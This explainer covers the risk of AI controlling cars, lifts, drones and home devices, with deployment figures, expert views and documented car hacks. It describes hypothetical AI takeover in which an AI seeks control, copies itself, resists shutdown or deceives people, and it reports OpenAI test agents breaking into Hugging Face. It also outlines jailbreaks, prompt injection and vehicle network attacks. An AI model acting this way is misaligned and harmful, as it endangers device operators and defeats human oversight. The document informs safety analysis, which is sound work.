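# The risk of AI taking control of cars, lifts, drones and other everyday devices

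## Cars, lifts and drones as machines run by software

The risk of AI taking control of everyday devices is that an AI system, rather than the person using the device, could determine what a car, lift, drone or household appliance does, and that the person could be harmed as a result. The risk exists because manufacturers have spent decades replacing rods, cables and relays with software. Older cars had a cable from the accelerator pedal to the engine's throttle, whereas in current cars a computer reads sensors in the pedal and an electric motor moves the throttle.

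An "operator" is anyone who is driving, riding in, flying or supervising a device, including a passenger in a lift. A "fleet company" is a company that runs devices for others. Waymo, the driverless-taxi business of Google's parent Alphabet, is the largest American example.

### From pedal to wheel

Machines of this kind work in a loop. A sensor measures something. A controller (the computer and software that decide what the machine does next) compares the measurement with what it should be and sends a command to an actuator. The actuator turns the command into force or motion, and the sensor measures again.

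When a driver brakes for a red light in a car with electronically controlled hydraulic brakes, a travel sensor turns the pedal's position into an electrical signal. The controller reads that signal and the speed of each wheel, then calculates how much pressure each brake needs. It opens an inlet valve at each wheel, and fluid flows in from a pressurised reservoir, which an early system from Daimler and Bosch kept at 140 to 160 bar. The fluid pushes a piston that presses the pads against the disc, and the wheel slows. If a speed sensor shows that a wheel is about to lock, the controller opens an outlet valve to release some pressure. This loop repeats many times a second until the car stops.

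The brake valve opens when it receives a signal, which can come from the driver pressing the pedal, an emergency-braking system that has detected a pedestrian, or a fault. Most cars also have a hydraulic connection between the pedal and the brakes, so the driver can still slow the car when the electronics fail.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, sorts the parts of such machines into four layers. In a connected car, the lowest layer holds the cameras, radar and laser sensors, and the actuators for steering, braking and propulsion. The second holds the operating system and the data links inside the vehicle, and the third holds the software that perceives the road and plans a path. The top layer is outside the car and consists of maps, fleet data, remote diagnostics and over-the-air updates, which are new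 software that a maker sends to many devices through the network. Faults and attacks rarely stay in the layer where they begin. For example, if a false satellite signal gives the planning software the wrong position, the steering motor carries out a plan made for a different place.

Physical motion also leaves little time to correct errors. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres in a second, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer stays on a screen until somebody reads it.

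### Interlocks and safe states

Engineers assume that controllers will sometimes fail, so they add parts that work even when the controller doesn't. An interlock is a device, often mechanical or hard-wired, that prevents a dangerous motion whatever the controller commands. In a food processor, for example, a tab on the lid closes a switch in the motor's circuit, so the blade cannot turn with the lid off, even if the control chip signals the motor to run.

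A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when something fails. For a lift, that means standing still with the brake on. Designers prefer safe states that need neither power nor working software. Electricity holds a lift's brake off against springs, so in a power cut the springs apply the brake and stop the lift.

Not every machine has a safe resting condition. Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on, and brakes that switched off after a fault could kill people. Engineers therefore want electronic brakes to keep working after a fault, a property they call fail-operational. The problem is worse for a drone with several rotors, which stays up only while its controller keeps adjusting the motors.

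Interlocks are also limited to dangers that an engineer can define in advance and detect with a simple part, such as a missing lid or excessive speed. A simple part can't detect that a car is turning left when the driver wanted to go straight on, because the same movement of the steering motor is correct on one street and lethal on the next. Telling the two apart requires understanding the scene, so much of what protects a car's occupants has to be in the software.

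### Driving software, language models and agents

People use "AI" for several kinds of software that have little in common from a safety engineer's point of view. Driving and flight software does a single job. In a robotaxi, it takes in sensor data, estimates where other road users are heading, and picks a path and a speed. Large parts of it are neural networks trained on driving, but it cannot write an email or guess a password. It typically fails by misjudging a scene. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for.

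A language model is an AI system that is trained on text, and often images, and can issue commands to other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. If the tools include a car maker's app, the agent turns a request such as "get the car warm before I leave" into a series of commands and sends them to the car without anyone reading them first.

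People can misdirect language models in ways that don't apply to a brake controller. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a sign, so that it follows them instead of the user's.

Driving software and language models are becoming harder to tell apart. In their survey, Feng and colleagues describe end-to-end models that take in images and language and put out actions, and find that these models now control the high-level behaviour of many robots. They also explain why the safety training of chatbots carries over badly to machines. A text filter checks for harmful wording, not whether a movement is safe in a particular room with particular hardware. "Pass me the pan" contains no harmful wording, but a robot may endanger someone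 by obeying if the pan is full of boiling oil. The survey recommends checking each planned action against physical limits and keeping hardware safeguards beneath the software, which would give robots the interlocks that older machines already have.

### How an AI comes to control a device

An AI can reach the controls by installation, by connection or by break-in.

Installation means that the maker or the fleet company makes the AI the controller, as in Waymo's taxis and any car with a self-driving mode. The AI does not need to seize control, and safety depends on how well it drives and whether a person can step in. Takeover is when a person resumes control from the automation. This requires physical controls, and Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* notes that people who buy one will never be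 able to drive it.

When an AI is connected to a machine, other software moves the machine and the AI is an assistant that may send that software commands. How much harm the assistant can do depends on which commands the maker allows. An assistant that can open a car's doors could do more harm than one that can only set the cabin temperature. Makers are widening the range of commands. Tesla offers Grok on board the Cybercab. In Teslarati's *Tesla is building its own maps to fix Navigation issues*, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, promises navigation that owners can talk to and ask for different routes. Choosing a route is still far from steering, but it links the spoken assistant more closely to the driving software.

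In a break-in, an AI agent, or a person using one, finds a weakness in the device, the maker's servers or the owner's account and, without anyone's consent, sends commands that the device accepts as genuine. The update channel matters most because whoever controls it can replace the software on every connected device of a given model, so makers sign their updates cryptographically.

Shared software also spreads ordinary mistakes. In a 2026 recall, Waymo reported that all 3,791 driving systems it listed had the defect, according to papers published by the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). A bad batch of brake pads rarely affects nearly so large a share. A shared flaw does not always lead to a common-cause failure, in which one fault, command or outage disables many devices at the same time. A flaw in how software reads traffic cones affects a car only when it meets cones, whereas a faulty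 update or a failed server can stop a whole fleet within minutes.

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" only for cases where an AI system acts outside what its developers and users intended, in a way they cannot promptly stop. An incident can involve AI without meeting this definition. If a thief uses an AI agent to open a car, the thief still controls the agent. A robotaxi that misreads a building site has a defect, but this is not loss of control as long as the fleet company can promptly stop the car.

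### How operators come to harm

Most people picture unwanted motion, where the machine moves when it should stand still, goes the wrong way, or stops hard for no reason. The best-documented case of 2026 involved Waymo, which recalled 3,871 driving systems in June because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep going (NHTSA, 2026). Even so, on 5 November three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone in California, and a day later another tried to get past highway-patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's motor-vehicle department barred the company from freeways the following week and that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. According to Waymo, the construction-zone encounters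 caused no collisions or injuries.

Passengers experience the milder versions more often. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) mentions sudden stops and wrong turns as well as crashes. Most of the crashes are minor. According to *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), about 80% of this year's Waymo crashes in the county involved no apparent injury, and under 1% involved a suspected serious injury. The number of crashes there tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but by the company's own figures, the rate per million miles has fallen every year since 2023.

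A safe state can cause a different harm by trapping people. A lift that is stopped with its brake on cannot fall, but the person inside cannot get out. For most people this means an hour's inconvenience, but it can be fatal for someone who is ill or in a burning building. Passengers who try to climb out by themselves face a further risk. Electrically operated car doors can also trap people if they stay shut after a crash.

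When a machine loses a function, it stops doing something the operator depends on, such as lighting the road at night or heating a car in a snowdrift. Nothing moves that should not, and nobody is locked in. A lift that stops working is a nuisance on the second floor but a serious problem on the twentieth for a person in a wheelchair.

An AI connected only to a car's loudspeaker and screen can still contribute to a crash by distracting the driver. An alarm, a dashboard message or a talkative assistant can draw the driver's eyes from the road at the wrong moment. Engineers can easily overlook this risk when they rank devices by what the software can move.

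### Where these systems are in use in 2026

Supervised driving software in private cars is far more common than driverless taxis. Tesla sells its version as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026), drawing on the company's quarterly report, gives 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year before, and more than 100,000 users in the nine EU countries that allow it. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* reports that over 75% of Teslas delivered in North America in the third quarter came with the software, up from 55% in the second. Tesla now expects to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only in the areas where its own taxis run.

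Waymo's fleet is much smaller. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez) repeats a figure of 4,000 cars in October, with plans for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. These numbers come from people familiar with the matter, though the current figure is consistent with the recall filings. There are therefore more than 400 Tesla subscriptions for every Waymo taxi, and the typical operator of an AI-driven car still has a steering wheel and a duty to supervise the car.

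Waymo's cars, however, are heavily used. They serve 15 US cities, and in November a spokesperson again said they make over half a million trips a week. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that this official figure has not changed since March, while weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. Cars driving empty may explain some of the difference. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses state data to count a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September and finds that nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger.

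Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin on 3 September. It has a little over 800 driverless vehicles in Texas, but published counts differ on the mix of models. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) lists 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys, while Tesla Mag found 349 Cybercabs among 803 registered vehicles a few days earlier. In China, the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports a presence in 30 cities by October, some of them outside China, and about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. In some of the 30 cities, such as London, the company is only testing.

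All of these vehicles run on driving software. Language models appear in them mainly as assistants.

Lifts use very little AI to control their movement, where it would matter most. A conventional program speeds the lift car up along a set curve, slows it and levels it with the floor. Engineers have little reason to replace that program, since a lift shaft has no traffic and the stops never change. Lifts use AI for other tasks. In buildings with several lifts, dispatching software chooses which car answers each call, and manufacturers have used neural networks and related methods for this since the 1990s. Maintenance services collect data on door movements, vibration and motor current to predict which part will soon need repair. A poor dispatching choice makes someone wait longer, and a missed prediction can leave a worn door mechanism in place and a passenger stuck between floors. However,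 neither program moves the car, and the safety interlocks work independently of both. Some manufacturers also sell connections that let a phone or delivery robot call a lift, and an AI agent could use those too.

Software controls almost everything a drone does. The pilot uses the stick to command a tilt or a direction, and the flight controller calculates the motor speeds hundreds of times a second. In most drones, this inner loop is classical control engineering and contains no learned model. Camera drones add narrow AI that recognises obstacles or follows a cyclist. So far, developers have used language models only at a higher level, to turn a written request into a list of points to fly to.

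Language models come closest to the controls in homes, through their connections to household devices. A thermostat or oven still has its own simple controller, and a robot vacuum cleaner its own navigation software, but a language model can now send them commands. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, which both appeared in 2025, use a language model to control whatever locks, heaters, cameras and garage doors the household has linked to its account.

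## Four views of where the danger lies

People disagree about the danger of letting a language model unlock a front door. Some AI researchers fear that a very capable system will one day use such connections to pursue its own goals. Security researchers are more concerned about burglars or vandals taking over the connection. Safety engineers point to automation that manufacturers install deliberately but that misjudges a situation or confuses its operator. Others expect safety interlocks, differences between devices and ordinary regulation to keep accidents few and small. A person can hold more than one of these views, but they lead to different forecasts and budgets.

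### An AI that seizes control for its own ends

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of modern neural-network research, sets out this argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a machine could in principle be as intelligent as a person. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because it could copy itself and pool what all the copies had learned. Developers already know how to train software to pursue a goal. Such software has to form subgoals, and controlling its surroundings would help with almost any goal. If the goal leaves out human welfare, even through careless wording, people can become obstacles to it. Bengio imagines an AI asked to fix climate change that designs a virus to reduce the human population.

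He raises the objection that such harm won't necessarily happen just because it could. He replies that nobody yet knows how to make an AI's goals reliably match human intentions, and that a slight mismatch does more damage the more powerful the AI is.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman AI. He credited Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, with the argument that machines could overtake people partly because computers can exchange trillions of model parameters, while people pass on a few bits a second by talking.

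Bengio has since told a World Economic Forum podcast that AI systems already have goals "that we did not put in". Others see a similar warning in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research says in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* that far more extreme incidents might be possible within one to three years.

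Everyday devices play only a small part in Bengio's view of the danger. He expects that an AI that had mastered language but not robotics could still do great harm by manipulating people or paying them. He notes that criminals would carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that the customer was an AI. He also considers specialised AI much safer than general AI because, although it can make mistakes, people are unlikely to lose control of it. By that reasoning, a general-purpose agent with access to a robotaxi company's servers would be a greater worry than the driving software in its cars.

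Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more pessimistic. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, they write that an AI could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and could take over robots by breaking into them or by deceiving the people in charge. AI companies might even hand it fleets of robots. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI may not need robots, because a couple of human helpers with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

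Some safety researchers focus on the machines themselves. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, say accidents, misaligned goals and deliberate misuse can all lead to the same physical harm. They worry about terrorists using civilian drones and about a robot handing a knife to a toddler. In their view, existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact, so a robot could meet them and still do something that leads to an injury a minute later.

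### People who hijack devices with AI's help

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks AI matters mainly because it reduces the skill an attacker needs. An attacker has to find a flaw in a device's software and then work out how to use it to get in. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier argues that AI can increasingly do both, which gives unsophisticated attackers abilities far beyond their understanding. AI companies can watch for misuse of their own services, but this helps less as more people become able to run powerful models on their own computers. He considers internet-connected cars, refrigerators and security cameras particularly vulnerable because their software tends to be poor and often has no dedicated team to update it.

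He is nevertheless fairly optimistic about software in general. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, and a repaired flaw is gone for good. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he gives the example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

A browser updates itself within days, but a family may keep a refrigerator for fifteen years. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan therefore separate systems that their makers can patch quickly from those they cannot. They expect defenders to win eventually where patching is easy. For cars, refrigerators, lampposts and electrical transformers, they foresee "a few years of constant hacks" first.

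Vehicle security researchers complain about the same delay. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat* reports that Volkswagen took 18 months to start rolling out fixes for flaws that had let PCA Cyber Security hack one of its electric cars. Two other carmakers, which the article doesn't name, fixed different flaws in about two hours. Danila Parnishchev, PCA's head of security assessment, says carmakers have to fix bugs faster because AI is speeding up their discovery. Volkswagen replied that its customers' safety was never at risk.

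PCA counted 345 new automotive vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, 30% more than in the first, and high-severity findings rose from 75 to 161. These figures are weak evidence that cars have become more dangerous, because PCA works in car security, the count rises when more people look for flaws, and a severe flaw in a car's entertainment system may give no access to the brakes. The figures do suggest carmakers have more to repair than they did a few months earlier.

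### Automation that errs or confuses its operator

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that people can get hurt even when every part of a system does what its designers specified, because the parts can interact in harmful ways. The trade magazine *Control* quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed".

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson bases her alternative on systems theory and treats safety as a problem of control. MIT course slides on her accident model list what any controller, human or computer, needs: a goal, a way to change the system, a way to observe it, and a model of its current state. A controller with no faults of its own can still give a dangerous command if its model of the system is wrong. The Waymo cars that entered closed construction zones seem to be an example, since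 the recall concerned the software's behaviour and not a broken part.

In this account, accidents happen because a necessary constraint is missing. Older machinery supplied many constraints without anyone having to think about them. The accelerator cable, for example, normally opened the throttle only when a foot pressed the pedal. Where a motor opens the throttle instead, engineers have to write that rule into the software or add a part that enforces it.

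Even protective software can cause harm if it relies on wrong information. Leveson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane on the runway, while the plane was in the air. The plane skimmed over standing water and the software still treated it as airborne, so the reversers came on late. The plane overran the runway and two people died.

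Leveson also objects to the habit of blaming operators. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* retells her example of American railway workers in the late nineteenth century, who coupled wagons by hand. About 16,000 died in seven years, and managers blamed the deaths on workers' errors. The death rate fell once the government outlawed coupling by hand.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar case about self-driving cars. Koopman (2024) expects robot error to replace the human error that carmakers promise to remove, and asks whether software defects are "the new drunk driving". He told a congressional hearing that computers are "notoriously brittle when facing the unknown" (quoted by Carnegie Mellon University). In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) traces part of the difficulty to safety engineering.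 Engineers traditionally show that a machine is safe in a given environment, but public roads keep changing and nobody can fully define them.

Koopman doesn't think a good average is enough either. A fleet that crashed less often than human drivers could still put more of the risk on one group, such as pedestrians, or drive in a way that would be negligent for a human driver.

Many people are still involved when a car has no driver. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists supervisors, decision-makers, responders, people on standby and maintenance staff, any of whom can affect safety. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies automation at George Mason University, has focused on the supervisors. Her research suggests that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires them to step in, which is the job Tesla gives the owners of its supervised system.

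### An ordinary technology under ordinary controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people should treat AI as they treat electricity or the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that AI may change the world greatly, but expect the change to take decades. Adoption is slowest where errors can kill people. AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to become better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put cars that drove badly on public roads.

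Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to an AI with dangerous goals. If somebody told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its maker would redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something more important. They accept that an AI might behave well in tests and badly later, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is.

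Their proposed controls come largely from existing engineering. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning machine into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it passes a set limit. Under the rule of least privilege, each component gets only the access it needs. Lift engineers have long worked this way, and a cleverer control program could not override a lift's independent brake and interlocks. Lifts also come from different makers and decades, so a command that works on one may not work on another.

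Regulation and competition also work against less safe companies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Cruise, which had worse safety outcomes than Waymo, was set to shut down in 2025, and that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla fits this pattern less well, because its driving software keeps gaining subscribers even though Narayanan and Kapoor describe the company as aggressive and say critics often accuse it of using customers as beta testers. On the other hand, Waymo's fleet is still small for a project that began in 2009, which supports their forecast of slow adoption.

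Their claim that accidents will do damage "primarily locally" means that the country which regulates badly will suffer most of the damage. A single accident could still involve many machines. They concede one large exception, an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device. The harm they mention there is loss of data, but the same agent could presumably also move things.

Fast Company (2026) gives a more guarded version of this view. It says many risks of robotaxis and industrial robots are well understood and therefore well controlled, and that more trouble is likely where people apply AI haphazardly and with little oversight.

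### The next serious accident, and where to spend money

None of these writers gives a detailed forecast of the next serious accident with an everyday device, but their arguments point to different ones.

If Bengio is right, an incident might begin when an AI agent working on an unrelated task gains access to a company's servers, copies itself and resists attempts to stop it. This may not look like a device accident at first. The agent might use cars or drones among other things, and switching off one car would achieve little. If Schneier is right, a person with a grudge or a ransom demand might use an AI agent's expertise to attack a model of car whose owners are still waiting for an update. Leveson and Koopman would expect investigators to find a situation that the designers had not foreseen, and perhaps an operator who had three seconds to understand it, rather than an intruder or a broken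 part. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect something similar, but with a limited number of victims and a familiar aftermath of recalls, lawsuits and a suspended licence.

The proposed responses also differ. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, wants to develop AI that explains the world but has no goals, and to use it to monitor and constrain AI agents. He also wants regulation, and wants international organisations to control the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

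Schneier and Raghavan would put refrigerators and thermostats behind restrictive, up-to-date firewalls. They would also have defensive AI agents continuously attack a company's own software to check which flaws are real and whether the repairs work.

Leveson's school would spend the money earlier, at the design stage. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2004), Marais, Dulac and Leveson recommend removing hazards, separating parts that don't need to affect each other, and fitting interlocks. They put less faith in redundancy. Two computers running the same faulty program, for example, will make the same error. Koopman would add training. According to a University of Florence notice for a talk on his book, anyone working on AI in physical machines needs to know safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction. James (2026) reports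 on another of his talks and gives its message in the title, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*.

Narayanan and Kapoor would fund measures that build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. This includes incident reporting, early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and research into how attackers actually use AI. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan says that safety does not require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, is similarly sceptical in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He warns that companies might meet a mandatory shutdown rule and then stop competing on safety.

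Much of this spending addresses more than one of the dangers. A door interlock protects a passenger from both hackers and software errors, and Schneier, Narayanan and Kapoor all recommend least privilege. The views conflict mainly over access to powerful models. Bengio would restrict it until developers can show that a model is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders everywhere to have such models, and they fear that if most products relied on a few models, one flaw would expose all those products at once.

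### Five questions that divide them

1. **What can software physically do?** Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits that a controller cannot override. Leveson's work suggests that digital control has removed many of the old ones, so the answer may differ between a lift and a car.

2. **How does an AI reach the controls?** In Koopman's cases the maker has put it there. Schneier expects intruders to exploit flaws, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could talk people into giving it access.

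3. **Would it act against its operator unprompted?** Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told the Los Angeles Times that even the most sophisticated agent sits "dormant" until a person gives it an objective. Bengio could agree with that and still be worried, because the subgoals he fears arise after somebody has set the objective.

4. **How many devices fail together?** A misjudged junction injures the people at that junction. A flaw in a shared server can reach much further, as one man discovered when he tried to steer his own robot vacuum cleaner and, as Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, notes, ended up controlling 7,000 of them.

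5. **Can people take over?** Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring to bring a person in when it matters. Cummings's research casts doubt on whether that person will be paying attention, and in a car without a steering wheel or pedals, attention would not be enough.

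## Cars: what software can make them do

In almost every new car, software can apply the brakes and increase the engine's power, and in most it can also turn the steering wheel. Emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping depend on this. How far an intruder or a faulty program could control the car depends on which messages reach the brakes, engine and steering, and on what the driver can still do manually.

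### How a command travels through a car

A car has dozens of controllers, and some models have more than a hundred. Different controllers run the brakes, the steering motor, the wipers, the seats and the screen. Separate wires between every pair would be heavy and expensive, so the controllers share a few cables. The most common design is the CAN (controller area network) bus, which Bosch developed in the 1980s. Each message has a label for its subject, such as wheel speed, followed by a value. Every controller on the cable receives every message and acts on those with labels relevant to its job.

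A basic CAN message does not identify its sender, so the brake controller will act on a correctly labelled request to slow down whether it came from the radar that tracks the car ahead or from a radio that someone has tampered with. This mattered little when nobody could reach the cable without opening up the car.

Lane keeping shows how software normally steers a car. A camera detects the painted line, and the driver-assistance computer calculates how far the car has drifted and sends a steering request over the network. The steering controller checks that the request is within its limits, then runs an electric motor that turns the front wheels to bring the car back towards the middle of the lane.

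The entertainment system has Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and often a mobile connection, so it is the part of the car that outsiders can reach most easily. Carmakers therefore put it on a separate network and connect that to the driving network through a gateway, a small computer that reads each message and passes on only the kinds its designers have allowed. The gateway may send the car's speed to the screen, for example, but it should never pass a steering request from the screen to the driving network. It still has to let some commands through, because drivers use the touchscreen to set the heating or switch off lane keeping. An intruder who controls the screen can probably do those things too, and one who can change the gateway's software can change what it lets through.

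Whether the operator can overrule the software depends partly on which mechanical links remain.

| Function | Link between operator and machinery | Software that can also command it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Steel column in nearly all cars; none in Tesla's Cybertruck | Lane keeping, automatic parking, self-driving |
| Brakes | Hydraulic connection in most cars, at least as a backup | Emergency braking, cruise control, stability control, self-driving |
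| Accelerator | None in current cars | Cruise control, automatic parking, self-driving |

Some designs fall in between. Infiniti's Q50 steers electronically, but a clutch reconnects the steering column if the electronics fail.

In a car with a steel steering column, the steering motor turns the same wheel the driver is holding, so the driver can feel the movement and resist it. The hydraulic link in the brakes is less dependable against a hostile command, because the anti-lock system's valves sit between the pedal and the wheels. A controller that holds those valves in the wrong position can stop the pedal from working.

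### What researchers have made cars do

In July 2015, two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took over a Jeep Cherokee from ten miles away while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it. According to ITS International (2015), they began with the air conditioning, entertainment system and wipers, then cut the transmission so the car slowed to a halt. Later they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch while Greenberg pumped the pedal. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

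Valasek and Miller's 2015 attack was new because it was wireless. In 2013, they had controlled a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape from a laptop plugged into the car (Scientific American, *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*). Critics of such experiments had said that an attacker would need close physical access. Valasek and Miller answered them in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* by sending messages to the internal network of a car that nobody had modified.

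The Jeep's controllers blocked commands to jerk the steering wheel or slam on the brakes above 5 mph (8 km/h). The researchers found a way around that check in 2016, but Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, replied that they had not shown a new way to break in remotely.

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles because, it told NHTSA, outsiders could access and manipulate their networked control systems. According to the recall text, the wireless carrier closed the connection that the researchers had used, but this might not protect every vehicle. Owners had to install the update from a USB stick or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists about 75% of the vehicles as repaired by April 2016 and almost 99% by July 2017, so hundreds of thousands of vehicles went without the update for at least nine months.

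Ten years later, researchers gained more control over the steering of another car. PCA Cyber Security, then called PCAutomotive, broke into a 2020 Nissan Leaf through the Bluetooth connection of its entertainment system. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that the team could then reach the car over the internet, operate its doors, windows, lights and mirrors, and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) states that they did not control the accelerator or brakes.

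A driver who could still brake would have had some defence, but perhaps not enough at speed, because a car at 100 km/h can cross into the oncoming lane in about a second. The company first contacted Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed the findings in January 2024. Nissan declined to tell SecurityWeek what countermeasures it had taken, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many Leafs are still vulnerable.

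The Volkswagen ID.4 case, which became widely known in November 2026, involved much less control over the car's movement. In Budapest, PCA Cyber Security showed Times journalists that it could operate the heating, wipers and sunroof from a computer outside the car. It also tracked the car and recorded a conversation through the emergency-call microphone. Rinnovabili.it's *Attacco hacker Volkswagen* notes that nobody demonstrated control of the steering, brakes or accelerator, but that unwanted heat in summer or an open roof in the rain might force a driver to stop.

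Volkswagen says that intruders cannot reach those three systems, and no published result contradicts this. However, Autotypos' *«Χάκαραν» αυτοκίνητο και απέκτησαν πρόσβαση στο μικρόφωνο και τις λειτουργίες του* (2026) reports that the researchers got past the protection that isolates the entertainment system from other parts of the car. Volkswagen's assurance that its customers were never at risk is harder to accept in full, because switching off the wipers on a motorway in heavy rain could be dangerous. An attacker would still have needed either access to the inside of the car, or to be within Bluetooth range and persuade someone to accept a pairing request.

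PCA first told Volkswagen about the underlying Bluetooth flaws on 19 June 2024, more than two years before many cars received a fix, according to Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026). Reports that Volkswagen took 18 months to act seem to count from a later warning about the ID.4. The flaws were in software from the supplier OpenSynergy, which issued patches in September 2024, but some carmakers did not receive them until June 2025. In about early November 2026, Volkswagen began sending an over-the-air update to ID.4s with the oldest software. Some cars with newer software have to go to a workshop, while those with version 5.6 or later are unaffected.

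In another case from 2026, Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found login weaknesses in the servers that two carmakers use for their phone apps. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that they could impersonate an owner, unlock the car and start its engine, all without being near it. The flaws affected one maker's connected cars in the United States and the other's in Australia, the United States and Canada. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, helped with part of the search, but the two men directed the work and had spent weeks on it. Both makers fixed the flaws quickly.

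Most cars will not move off until they detect the key, even if the engine has been started remotely. But an engine started in a closed garage can fill it with carbon monoxide, and unlocking a door can endanger someone who is hiding from a violent partner. The servers in this case treated the researchers' commands as the owner's, so the controls inside the car accepted them.

### Are the flaws moving out of the car?

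In a study published in the *Software Quality Journal*, Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024. According to the Polish technology site CHIP, flaws ten years earlier were concentrated in the systems that control the vehicle directly. The share in phone apps, web services and cloud servers has since almost tripled, and more of those flaws count as serious or critical. Some are as basic as an unchanged factory-set administrator password.

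Two other studies support the general direction. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) describes a similar change in a larger collection of 1,663 vulnerabilities from 2018 to September 2024. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) places 321 of its vulnerabilities (49.5%) outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms. It also reports that a connected car communicates with an average of 5.1 such platforms.

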